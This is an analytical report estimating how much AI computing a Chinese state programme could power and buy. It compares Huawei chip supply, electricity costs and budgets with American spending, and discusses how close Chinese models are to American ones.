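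A national electricity surplus doesn't guarantee local capacity, and every large data centre needs its own substation and grid connection. Wood Mackenzie expects grid constraints to push some projects out of the eight computing hubs. The council warns that severe cold could cause local shortages this winter. In August 2022, a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan so sharply that the province ordered factories to close for days. Beijing could exempt a national AI project from such an order, but other customers would then lose more power.

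### Cheap power and discounts for domestic chips

Data centres in Inner Mongolia can buy green power for around 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua, while American industry pays an average of 8 or 9 cents. Outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, which reduces the electricity needed for chillers. A site drawing 1 GW all year would pay about 3.1 billion yuan at the Inner Mongolian price, compared with 5.3 billion at an assumed coastal price of 0.6 yuan.

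The electricity discounts of up to half in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are only for data centres that use domestic chips, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. Technology companies had complained that these chips raised their power bills. The newspaper put the chips' electricity use 30 to 50 per cent above that of Nvidia's weakened H20 for the same output. The gap with Nvidia's best systems is much larger.

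### The bill for one million H100-equivalents

Huawei rates its Atlas 950 cabinet, which holds 64 Ascend 950DT chips, at about 100 kilowatts and 58.8 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. An H100 performs about 1.98 quadrillion, so a cabinet provides about 30 H100-equivalents. One million H100-equivalents would take some 33,700 cabinets, which would draw about 3.4 gigawatts.

Cooling and power distribution add to this. ASHRAE, an engineering society, puts the overhead at about 10 per cent for well-designed liquid-cooled sites and 40 to 60 per cent for traditional ones. The table assumes 20 per cent everywhere, which is the most that China allows for new data centres in its hubs. It also assumes full power all year and a price of 0.35 yuan:

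| System | H100-equivalents each | Power each (kW) | Power for 1 million, with cooling (GW) | Yearly use (TWh) | Yearly bill (billion yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | 30 | 100 | 4.0 | 35.4 | 12.4 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 303 | 559 | 2.2 | 19.4 | 6.8 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 182 | 145 | 0.96 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 630 | 227 | 0.43 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

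The figures for the CloudMatrix and the GB200, both older systems, come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The power rating for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, comes from Nvidia, and the throughput figure is half the 4-bit training rate listed by Hashrate Index, a data site.

Oddly, Huawei's newer Atlas system looks less efficient than the CloudMatrix. This is probably because the Atlas figure of 100 kilowatts is close to the most the cabinet can draw, while the CloudMatrix figure is an analyst's estimate for the whole system. But the Atlas figure leaves out the separate cabinets for network equipment, so a range of 2.2 to 4 GW is safer than either number alone.

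Nvidia's 227 kilowatts is also a design limit, and Nvidia warns that it does not predict actual use. Nvidia expects 40,000 Rubin chips to fit within 100 megawatts if power is managed carefully, which would reduce the power needed for one million H100-equivalents to about 0.29 GW. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a plan from the server maker Supermicro, allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 chips, or about 0.5 GW for the same computing capacity. Much of Rubin's efficiency lead also comes from low-precision arithmetic, and at 16 bits it is only about as efficient as the GB200.

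The hardware costs far more than the electricity. One million H100-equivalents would take about 2.15 million Ascend 950DTs, which would cost 540 billion yuan at September's quoted price, or about 290 billion at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed. The yearly power bill for the Atlas system is 2 to 4 per cent of the chips' cost.

The same computing power in GB200 racks would cost about 146 billion yuan, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of $3.9 million per rack, including networking and storage. Memory has become more expensive since that estimate, so new racks may cost more. On these figures, the Huawei chips alone would cost between 150 billion and 390 billion yuan more than complete Nvidia systems. Free electricity for four years would save about 50 billion yuan.

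The discounts for domestic chips do more to reduce running costs. A 50 per cent cut would lower the CloudMatrix bill to 3.4 billion yuan, close to the full-price bill for a GB200 owner. The Atlas bill would still be 6.2 billion yuan, more than twice the GB200 figure.

### How much of an advantage is it?

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) helped to popularise the idea that China can accept less efficient machines because it has abundant power. This is true of the machines China can build. A Chinese operator can use more than twice as much power for the same work without exhausting the grid, while an American operator might not be able to get the power at all.

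American data centre builders face long delays in getting power. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that large new data centres could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. A typical American power plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation. Some AI companies avoid the queue by installing gas turbines on site, but turbine makers also have long backlogs.

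These delays can cost more than the electricity. If the $35 billion of Nvidia products in Jensen Huang's 1 GW data centre lost their value evenly over four years, leaving them idle for one year would waste almost $9 billion. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity would cost about $0.8 billion a year. Connecting data centres quickly is therefore worth much more to China than its low electricity prices.

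China has too few chips to make full use of its ability to expand electricity supply. The 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies will probably make in 2026 would need between 2.4 and 5.3 GW, including cooling. The NEA forecasts 100 TWh of extra demand a year, which equals 11.4 GW of continuous power, at least twice as much. Some of that power will go to ordinary servers and imported chips. Even so, more electricity would not increase the speed of Huawei's chips or improve CXMT's memory yields.

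Nvidia's customers face a different constraint. Nvidia's 2026 output of about 23 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 10 to 22 GW, depending on the mix of Blackwell and Rubin chips. Much of that load has to be connected in the United States, so power already affects how quickly American companies can use the chips they buy.

### When power would begin to decide the outcome

Electricity would become a serious constraint for China if it added about 3 million to 5 million H100-equivalents a year. At the efficiency of today's Huawei systems, that much new hardware would account for all the growth in electricity demand from computing that the National Energy Administration expects. Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to produce that much before 2029 unless memory yields improve much faster than forecast.

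The 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 would need 27 to 40 GW, or 230 to 350 TWh a year, if they were as efficient as the CloudMatrix. That is 40 to 60 per cent of the yearly growth the NEA expects in national electricity consumption. More efficient chips would need less power, and coal plants could supply some of it, but planners would have to start building power lines and substations about two years before the chips arrived.

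A very large single site could reach local supply limits sooner. Huawei systems matching the 145,000 H100s that Grok 4 needed would draw 0.3 to 0.6 GW, which a strong regional grid could supply. One million H100-equivalents at one site would use a quarter to a half of the capacity of a typical ultra-high-voltage line.

Foreign chips would let China use its power surplus much sooner. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would need only about 0.8 GW, so Beijing could probably power them soon after allowing them into the mainland.

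## How much computing a state programme could buy

For the next few years, China can power more accelerators than it can make or import. An estimate of a state programme's computing can therefore leave electricity aside and compare money with chips. The programme can't use more chips than it can pay for, or more than the share of supply that Beijing is willing to take from other users. Its gain in a year is the smaller of these two amounts:

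- Affordable computing = budget × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per H100-equivalent
- Available computing = total supply × share the state takes

### The starting assumptions

The three budgets are 100 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan a year. The middle one (about $59 billion) is again the yearly average of the draft data-centre plan described by Constantin (2026) in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*.

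Half of each budget goes on accelerators. Jensen Huang's figures imply a higher share, 58 to 70 per cent, but they include Nvidia's networking equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports the broker Bernstein's estimate that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the total. Spending half on accelerators leaves room for those systems, networking, staff and power.

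The price is $20,000 a chip, which Epoch AI assumed for the Ascend 950DT. In September, Reuters reported much higher prices for that chip and lower ones for Huawei's other models. Combining those prices with Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 output gives:

| Chip | Price (yuan) | Units in 2026 | Total cost (billion yuan) | Yuan per H100-equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ascend 950PR | 80,000 | 750,000 | 60 | 160,000 |
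| Ascend 910C | 110,000 | 430,000 | 47 | 140,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 250,000 | 320,000 | 80 | 500,000 |
| All | 125,000 (average) | 1,500,000 | 187 | 210,000 |

The average of 125,000 yuan is about $18,400, so $20,000 is a reasonable average price for the whole mix, but it is far too low for the 950DT.

Huawei's own revenue forecast is much lower than 187 billion yuan. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected about $12 billion, or 82 billion yuan, from AI chips this year. That forecast fits Epoch AI's volumes if it included few 950DTs, which were due only in the fourth quarter. The 950PRs and 910Cs alone would cost 84 billion yuan at the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year.

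The final assumption is that the state takes half of Huawei's output and leaves the rest for companies. This share is arbitrary, and it affects the estimate more than any other assumption.

### Three budgets

Huawei's 1.5 million chips provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each on average. Half of the output is 440,000.

| Yearly budget (billion yuan) | Chips the money could buy | H100-equivalents the money could buy | H100-equivalents gained | Limit |
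|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 370,000 | 220,000 | 220,000 | Money |
| 400 | 1.5 million | 860,000 | 440,000 | Supply |
| 1,000 | 3.7 million | 2.2 million | 440,000 | Supply |

With 400 billion yuan, the programme could afford roughly all the accelerators Huawei makes in 2026. The chips alone would cost about $30 billion, or 0.14 per cent of GDP. If the state bought only half of them, it would spend 102 billion yuan on accelerators and about as much again on everything else, leaving almost 200 billion yuan unspent.

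The 1 trillion yuan programme would buy no more computing than the 400 billion yuan one. It could offer Huawei more for each chip, but memory makers would still produce the same number of stacks that year, so the extra money would mainly raise prices for every buyer.

More money buys more computing up to a budget of about 200 billion yuan. To get more computing beyond that point, Beijing has to take a larger share of hardware output, allow imports or wait for production to grow.

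Waiting wouldn't get a programme much more computing at first. Huawei will probably make around 800,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, and Epoch AI expects about 1 million in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A programme that began in 2027 and took half of both years' output would have about 900,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. That total would be somewhat larger if Huawei kept making chips with slower memory.

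### Changing the assumptions

This table changes one assumption at a time in the 400 billion yuan case for 2026:

| Change | H100-equivalents gained | Limit |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 440,000 | Supply |
| Each chip costs $10,000 | 440,000 | Supply |
| Each chip costs $37,000 | 440,000 | Supply, narrowly |
| The state takes a quarter of Huawei's output | 220,000 | Supply |
| The state takes all of Huawei's output | 860,000 | Money, narrowly |
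| The state takes half of all Chinese output | 550,000–650,000 | Supply |
| Huawei makes 2 million chips | 590,000 | Supply |
| Beijing admits the H200s in Hong Kong, at $25,000 each | about 1 million | Money |
| The same, at 437,350 yuan each | about 660,000 | Money |

Even if every chip cost as much as a 950DT, the programme could still afford half of Huawei's output. But a small programme that spent 50 billion yuan on 950DTs alone would get 200,000 of them, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, which is fewer than Grok 4 needed.

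The price of computing could fall in 2027. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). It plans to double performance with this generation, so computing will get cheaper if the new chips cost less than twice as much as the old ones.

The figure of 2 million chips comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, which made a deliberately generous forecast to argue that Huawei would still fall behind Nvidia. The same forecast puts Huawei's 2027 output at 4 million chips. Half of those would cost $40 billion at $20,000 each, more than the $29 billion that a 400 billion yuan programme has for accelerators. Money would then limit purchases within a year, but the memory shortage makes an output of 4 million chips very unlikely.

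No other change adds as much computing as quickly as imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the figure of 600,000 H200s to two people familiar with the matter. After buying half of Huawei's output, the programme would have 98 billion yuan left for accelerators, enough to buy nearly all of the H200s at $25,000 each.

Buyers in China have paid far more than that. A university bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each, or about $64,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). At that price the money would buy only about 220,000 cards. A purchase of two cards is weak evidence for the price of a bulk order, and Beijing controls the import licences, so the state could probably pay much less.

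The draft plan's 80 per cent rule for Chinese technology would be a tighter constraint. If officials applied it to spending on accelerators, the programme could add only about 150,000 H200s to its Huawei chips.

Half of each kind of chip would give the programme a rated 440,000 H100-equivalents: 190,000 from 950PRs, 170,000 from 910Cs and 80,000 from 950DTs. The 950PRs are poorly suited to training, which leaves 250,000 for that work.

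If those chips delivered 40 per cent of their rated speed for 100 days, they could do 1.7 times as much training as Grok 4 needed. At 25 per cent, which is plausible with Huawei's weaker software, they would barely complete one such run. Both estimates assume that engineers could use the two kinds of chip together. With the 910Cs alone, the programme could do as much training as Grok 4 needed in 100 days at 40 per cent, but would need about five months at 25 per cent.

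**Training and running models.** A laboratory can't use all its training chips for one run, because it also needs some for experiments. If experiments took half, the remaining 125,000 H100-equivalents would complete a run like Grok 4's in just under four months at 40 per cent utilisation, or about six months at 25 per cent. If many people used its models, the programme would also need some 910Cs and 950DTs, alongside the 950PRs, to serve them.

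A programme accumulates more computing the longer its chips stay in use. If it gained 440,000 H100-equivalents a year, it would level off at about 1.8 million if chips lasted four years and 3.1 million if they lasted seven. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt American data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Chinese operators have good reason to keep old chips running when they can't easily replace them, although older chips use more power for the same work.

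### What diversion would cost companies

China has few accelerators that the state could buy without taking them from other users. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. Reuters found that a smaller chipmaker, Iluvatar CoreX, had diverted processors meant for its own use to supply ByteDance.

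The 440,000 H100-equivalents would be 23 to 31 per cent of the computing power China is likely to add inside its borders in 2026, counting domestic production, legal imports and smuggled chips. The best training chips would be especially scarce. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production in 2026, so if the state took the other half, ByteDance, Alibaba and other buyers would get none until production grew. Huawei may deliver some of DeepSeek's chips in 2027, which would leave more of the 2026 supply for others.

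If the diverted chips were never idle and rented for 15 yuan an hour per H100-equivalent, they would earn cloud companies about 58 billion yuan a year. Buying, housing and running them would cost about 51 billion a year over four years. By this rough calculation, the companies would lose about 7 billion yuan a year in profit, which the state could easily pay.

Their customers would lose more. Some would pay higher rents, and others would find no capacity to rent and have to delay or cancel products. Companies that depend on their own models would also fall behind foreign competitors, a loss that the rental price does not include.

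American policy has increased the harm to Chinese companies from diverting their computing to a state programme. Overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Before the November rule, IFP expected this overseas capacity to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, twice Huawei's output in 2026. Companies that lose this growth will try to replace it in China. Tencent has already warned that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and DeepSeek and other buyers are waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

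Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that large companies with their own data centres would cope best. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax are the most exposed because they would have to rent from their rivals. Diversion could therefore harm small laboratories that are themselves trying to build frontier models the most.

A state programme would do much less harm to other chip users if it lent its chips to the companies that would otherwise have bought them. If DeepSeek got its 160,000 chips through the programme instead of ordering them directly, other users would be no worse off. But China would have no more computing, and the programme's budget would mostly replace DeepSeek's own spending.

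The state could also rent machines that already exist. Renting 360,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China, would cost about 47 billion yuan a year at 15 yuan an hour each. The programme would have this computing within months, but the chips would be scattered and a mixture of old and new. Most of these machines also seem to be in use. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies needed 2.8 million H100-equivalents for training and for serving users, almost the same as its count of the chips available at home and abroad. ChinaTalk acknowledged a great deal of guesswork, so the match is only weak evidence that little capacity is idle.

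### When money could become the limit

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes at least 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At $20,000 each, Ascend 950DT chips cost about $40,000 per H100-equivalent. If that price did not fall, the whole output would cost $480 billion, or 2.2 per cent of China's 2026 GDP. It would be 1.9 per cent of 2030 GDP if nominal growth stayed at this year's projected 3.8 per cent.

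The price of a given amount of computing normally falls over time. If each dollar bought four times as much computing in 2030, the same output would cost $120 billion, or 0.6 per cent of 2026 GDP. Buildings, networks and running costs would roughly double the bill in either case.

| Yearly budget in 2030 (billion yuan) | Gain at $40,000 per H100-equivalent | Gain at $10,000 per H100-equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|
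| 100 | 0.2 million | 0.7 million |
| 400 | 0.7 million | 2.9 million |
| 1,000 | 1.8 million | 6 million |

The last figure is capped at half of the 12 million, the most the state would take, although the money alone would buy 7.4 million. In every other case, money is the limit. Buying the full half would take about 820 billion yuan a year at the lower price and 3.3 trillion at the higher price. The larger sum is well above the level at which borrowing becomes a serious burden.

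A fourfold improvement in computing per dollar by 2030 would require gains of about 41 per cent a year, but Huawei's prices have been rising. Epoch AI's optimistic case implies about 3 million Ascend 980s. At $10,000 per H100-equivalent, each chip would cost $40,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300 today.

Whether $40,000 is a realistic price for an Ascend 980 will depend largely on the cost of memory. Epoch AI assumes each chip has 384 gigabytes, which would cost less than $6,000 at $15 a gigabyte. At the price a Shenzhen broker quoted this year for smuggled memory, the same amount would cost about $43,000, more than the assumed price of the whole chip.

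Output may also fall short of the optimistic case. If Huawei made only 2 million H100-equivalents in 2030, twice Epoch AI's estimate for 2028, the state's half would be 1 million. At $10,000 each, buying and housing them would cost about 136 billion yuan, so a programme with a 400 billion yuan budget would still be limited by supply. Money would become the limit only if China succeeds in expanding its memory production.

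### Spending now to raise supply later

A 400 billion yuan programme would have almost 200 billion yuan a year that it couldn't spend on Huawei chips. It could use some of this money to increase production instead.

The state would do better to seek more processors by changing SMIC's priorities before it builds more factories. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. TrendForce sees little room for SMIC to expand because imports of critical machines and spare parts are restricted, and it estimates yields of around 20 per cent for SMIC's newest processes.

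Memory offers a better return. If the state paid CXMT to move 70,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its planned capacity at the end of 2026, from ordinary memory to HBM, each wafer would provide enough HBM for four Ascend 950DTs at present yields. Assuming a 20 per cent loss in packaging, as Epoch AI does for the 910C, the extra memory would support about 2.7 million chips a year, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than one and a half times Huawei's output in 2026.

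Compensating CXMT for about 50 billion yuan a year in lost sales would take only a quarter of the programme's unspent money, though phone and computer makers would pay more for ordinary memory. The state could also promise to buy CXMT's HBM even while yields were low. This would give its engineers more production runs to learn from, though it would not guarantee improvement.

Equipment is the main obstacle. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover the tools for filling the dies' vertical connections with copper, and the American company Lam Research faces restrictions on its etching tools but Japan's Tokyo Electron does not. Chinese toolmakers might supply the rest, but they would need time to build the machines, and CXMT would need time to get them working. Going from wafer to finished accelerator takes another five months, so money committed in early 2027 would probably add little computing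 before 2028.

Processors would soon become scarce too. If 70 per cent of phone-sized chips work, the extra accelerators would need about 11,000 advanced wafers a month, on top of the 9,000 that Huawei's 2026 output requires. That total of about 20,000 would equal the lowest estimate of China's current advanced production, leaving nothing for phones or for other AI chip companies, so Beijing would have to expand the processor factories.

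Huawei could increase output sooner by making more 950PRs, whose slower memory is easier to get. Another million would cost about 80 billion yuan at September's price, require only 3,300 wafers a month and provide 500,000 H100-equivalents. They would add little training capacity, but they could handle some of the user requests that would otherwise go to better chips. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's roadmap to 2029 that the company plans to rely on slower memory in later generations, although a large state order might change that.

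## Comparison with an American effort

Moving more of CXMT's capacity to high-bandwidth memory could add 1.4 million H100-equivalents a year to Chinese output from about 2028. Nvidia already makes that many in a little over three weeks. American companies buy most of Nvidia's output and divide it among several rival AI developers.

### Spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026; Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu will spend about 640 billion yuan ($94 billion). The four American companies will spend nearly eight times as much, and each month they will spend about as much as the hypothetical 400 billion yuan programme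 would in a year.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, only about two-thirds of Amazon's capital spending went to its cloud division. The Chinese total also includes offices and other property, so the ratio between the totals is probably still a fair guide to relative AI spending.

A single American developer's spending is easier to compare with a state programme. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, two-thirds of the 400 billion yuan programme. Anthropic rents much of its computing, and at 15 yuan an hour per H100-equivalent, $40 billion would rent about 2 million of them for a year. That is more than four times what the Chinese programme could gain in 2026.

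An American government programme could add to this. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Commission proposed no budget, but the Manhattan Project cost roughly 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year. With GDP now at about $32 trillion, the same share would be about $128 billion, more than twice the size of the Chinese programme.

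If the US government spent half of that $128 billion on Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, it would get 1.6 million chips, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, nine times the Chinese programme's 440,000. Yet the full $128 billion is less than a fifth of what the four companies already spend, so the government could probably make a bigger difference by combining existing computing than by buying its own.

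### Chips and sites

The 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia in 2026 exclude TPUs, the accelerators Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than twice the computing power of Huawei's output for the whole year. If TPU shipments were about 1 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter and stay at 2 million in the fourth, the 2026 total will be around 6 million.

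Amazon and AMD also make accelerators. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts each at a little over 220,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 132,000 for Huawei. Adding them brings the 2026 total to about 31 million. If the United States keeps the 72 per cent share of new capacity it has held since 2022, it would add about 22 million this year, while China adds 1.4 million to 1.9 million inside its borders, including imported and smuggled chips.

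Installed capacity is harder to measure. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI data from July 2026 on more than 60 very large sites, which together account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million. An estimate based on growth rates is slightly lower. World capacity was probably around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting all chips sold. If it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, it would have reached 40 million by the end of July.

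| H100-equivalents | United States | China |
|---|---:|---:|
| New capacity in 2026 | about 22 million | 1.4–1.9 million |
| Installed capacity, July 2026 | about 30 million | 2.5 million (official) |
| Sites among the world's 60 largest | most | 3 |

China has been falling behind on this measure. At the end of 2025, its official total was 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about 8 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide. By July its total had grown by about half, but world capacity had doubled, so its share fell to around 6 per cent.

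The sites on Epoch AI's list average about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run larger than Grok 4's. The first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips amounts to only 50,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents. The largest American projects will be well above that average. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will lease, from 2028 and 2029, two sites in Louisiana and Texas with a combined expected cost of $41 billion.

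### Why dollar totals mislead

A dollar buys more construction and more working hours in China, but less computing. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, an Nvidia B300 performs 0.34 trillion 4-bit operations a second per dollar, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 0.10 trillion. At the $37,000 Huawei quoted in September, the 950DT performs about 0.05 trillion, less than a sixth of the B300's figure.

Memory bandwidth per dollar is much closer. The two chips offer the same amount at Epoch AI's assumed prices, and the B300 offers about twice as much at September's price. A Chinese programme would therefore get better value from running models than from training them.

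Cheaper construction in China would not offset the higher cost of Huawei's chips and the extra power they need. A one-gigawatt American data centre costs about $55 billion at the middle of Jensen Huang's range, including about $20 billion for things other than Nvidia's products, and can hold roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's systems need 2.2 to 4 gigawatts for the same computing power. If a Chinese builder paid half as much per gigawatt for the buildings, cooling and power equipment, these would still cost $22 billion to $40 billion. The chips would add $43 billion to $80 billion, for a total of $65 billion to $120 billion.

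Lower salaries matter less. If an American laboratory employs 2,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, its payroll is $2 billion. A Chinese laboratory paying a third as much would save $1.3 billion, about 2 per cent of the 400 billion yuan programme's budget.

### Could China pool its chips?

American AI computing power has many owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Each trains its own models and keeps most of its methods secret, so they repeat much of one another's work. A Chinese programme could in principle avoid this duplication by putting its best chips and researchers in one place.

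If Beijing gave one laboratory all 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei makes in 2026, Chinese cloud companies would receive no Huawei chips. An American company that bought a fifth of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would still have 4.6 million, more than five times as many as the Chinese laboratory.

A one-fifth share is a generous assumption, however. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, an average of about 8 per cent each. A laboratory that received 8 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would gain 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

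| Chinese programme | American side | American advantage |
|---|---|---:|
| All of Huawei's output (880,000) | One company, a fifth of Nvidia's output (4.6 million) | 5 times |
| All of Huawei's output (880,000) | One laboratory, 8 per cent (1.9 million) | 2 times |
| Half of Huawei's output (440,000) | One laboratory, 8 per cent (1.9 million) | 4 times |
| Half of Huawei's output (440,000) | A pool with half of Nvidia's output (11.5 million) | 26 times |

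Pooling helps China a great deal. The United States has more than ten times China's national computing capacity, but a single American laboratory would have only two or four times as much as a pooled Chinese effort. China's whole installed capacity, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, may even be similar to what Anthropic uses. But Beijing could pool all of it only by shutting down everyone else's AI services, and the chips would still be of many kinds and in many provinces.

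Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs, but Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 1 million of them. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), SemiAnalysis blames this deal for limiting the training of Google's own models, because Google has no right to take the chips back. The contract therefore moved perhaps 2 million H100-equivalents from Google to a rival, more than twice Huawei's yearly output.

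Washington could also pool chips, and an openly announced Chinese programme would give it a reason to do so. It would face some of the same problems as Beijing, since Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips need different software, and the companies would resist sharing their methods. It would not need to solve all of them, because half of Nvidia's output for one year, placed at a few large sites, would amount to more than four times everything installed in China.

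### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in computing. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI measured how long China took to match each new American high on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

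That estimate is almost a year old, and there is little newer evidence. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that in July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, "undoubtedly" competitive. Praise from a rival suggests that the gap had not become enormous, but it does not measure its size. Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. OpenAI has an internal model whose pretraining is well ahead of that of its public models, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

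Three things help explain how Chinese developers stay so close.

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4, released seven months later. Grok 4 was a stronger model, but not in proportion to the extra computation.

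A developer can train its model to imitate the answers of a competitor's stronger model, a method called distillation. This spares the developer much of the trial and error of finding good answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would contain about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V3. They could still be valuable in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model to write code or use tools.

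Distillation can't fully explain K3's capabilities, because it works best on a base model that is already strong, and the student model learns only what the teacher can do. Brockman said it was too early to judge where K3's technology came from.

**Open publication.** Leading Chinese developers release their models' weights and often describe their methods, so one company's discovery soon helps the others. Epoch AI thinks these developers may also be more willing than secretive Western companies to share details of their models with Huawei, which would help Huawei design better chips and software. Publication makes China's divided industry work a little more like a single programme, but it also gives American companies the same methods.

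Public data has probably helped even more. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), a study on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, compared models trained with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can download those datasets, but leading companies now rely on private data. The largest models in the experiment were also trained with only 10^19 operations, one 50-millionth as many as Grok 4.

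### Do better algorithms help the follower?

Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, is improving faster. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how poor those predictions are, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code.

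Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power, so progress should slow unless a developer adds chips or improves its methods very quickly.

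OpenAI may have gained from both research and additional computing. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that solving the problem let it benefit from two years of ordinary research at once and use its spare computing. The blog post supports part of this account, since the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training.

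The measure itself calls for caution, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in what models can do. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model's good answers. According to METR's follow-up, which Techkoll summarises in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two indexes of overall ability show no similar jump.

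According to gw, the episode is bad for China. From 2023 to 2025, much of American progress came from the training stages that are easiest to imitate through distillation. If progress now depends more on pretraining, a follower will need more chips of its own.

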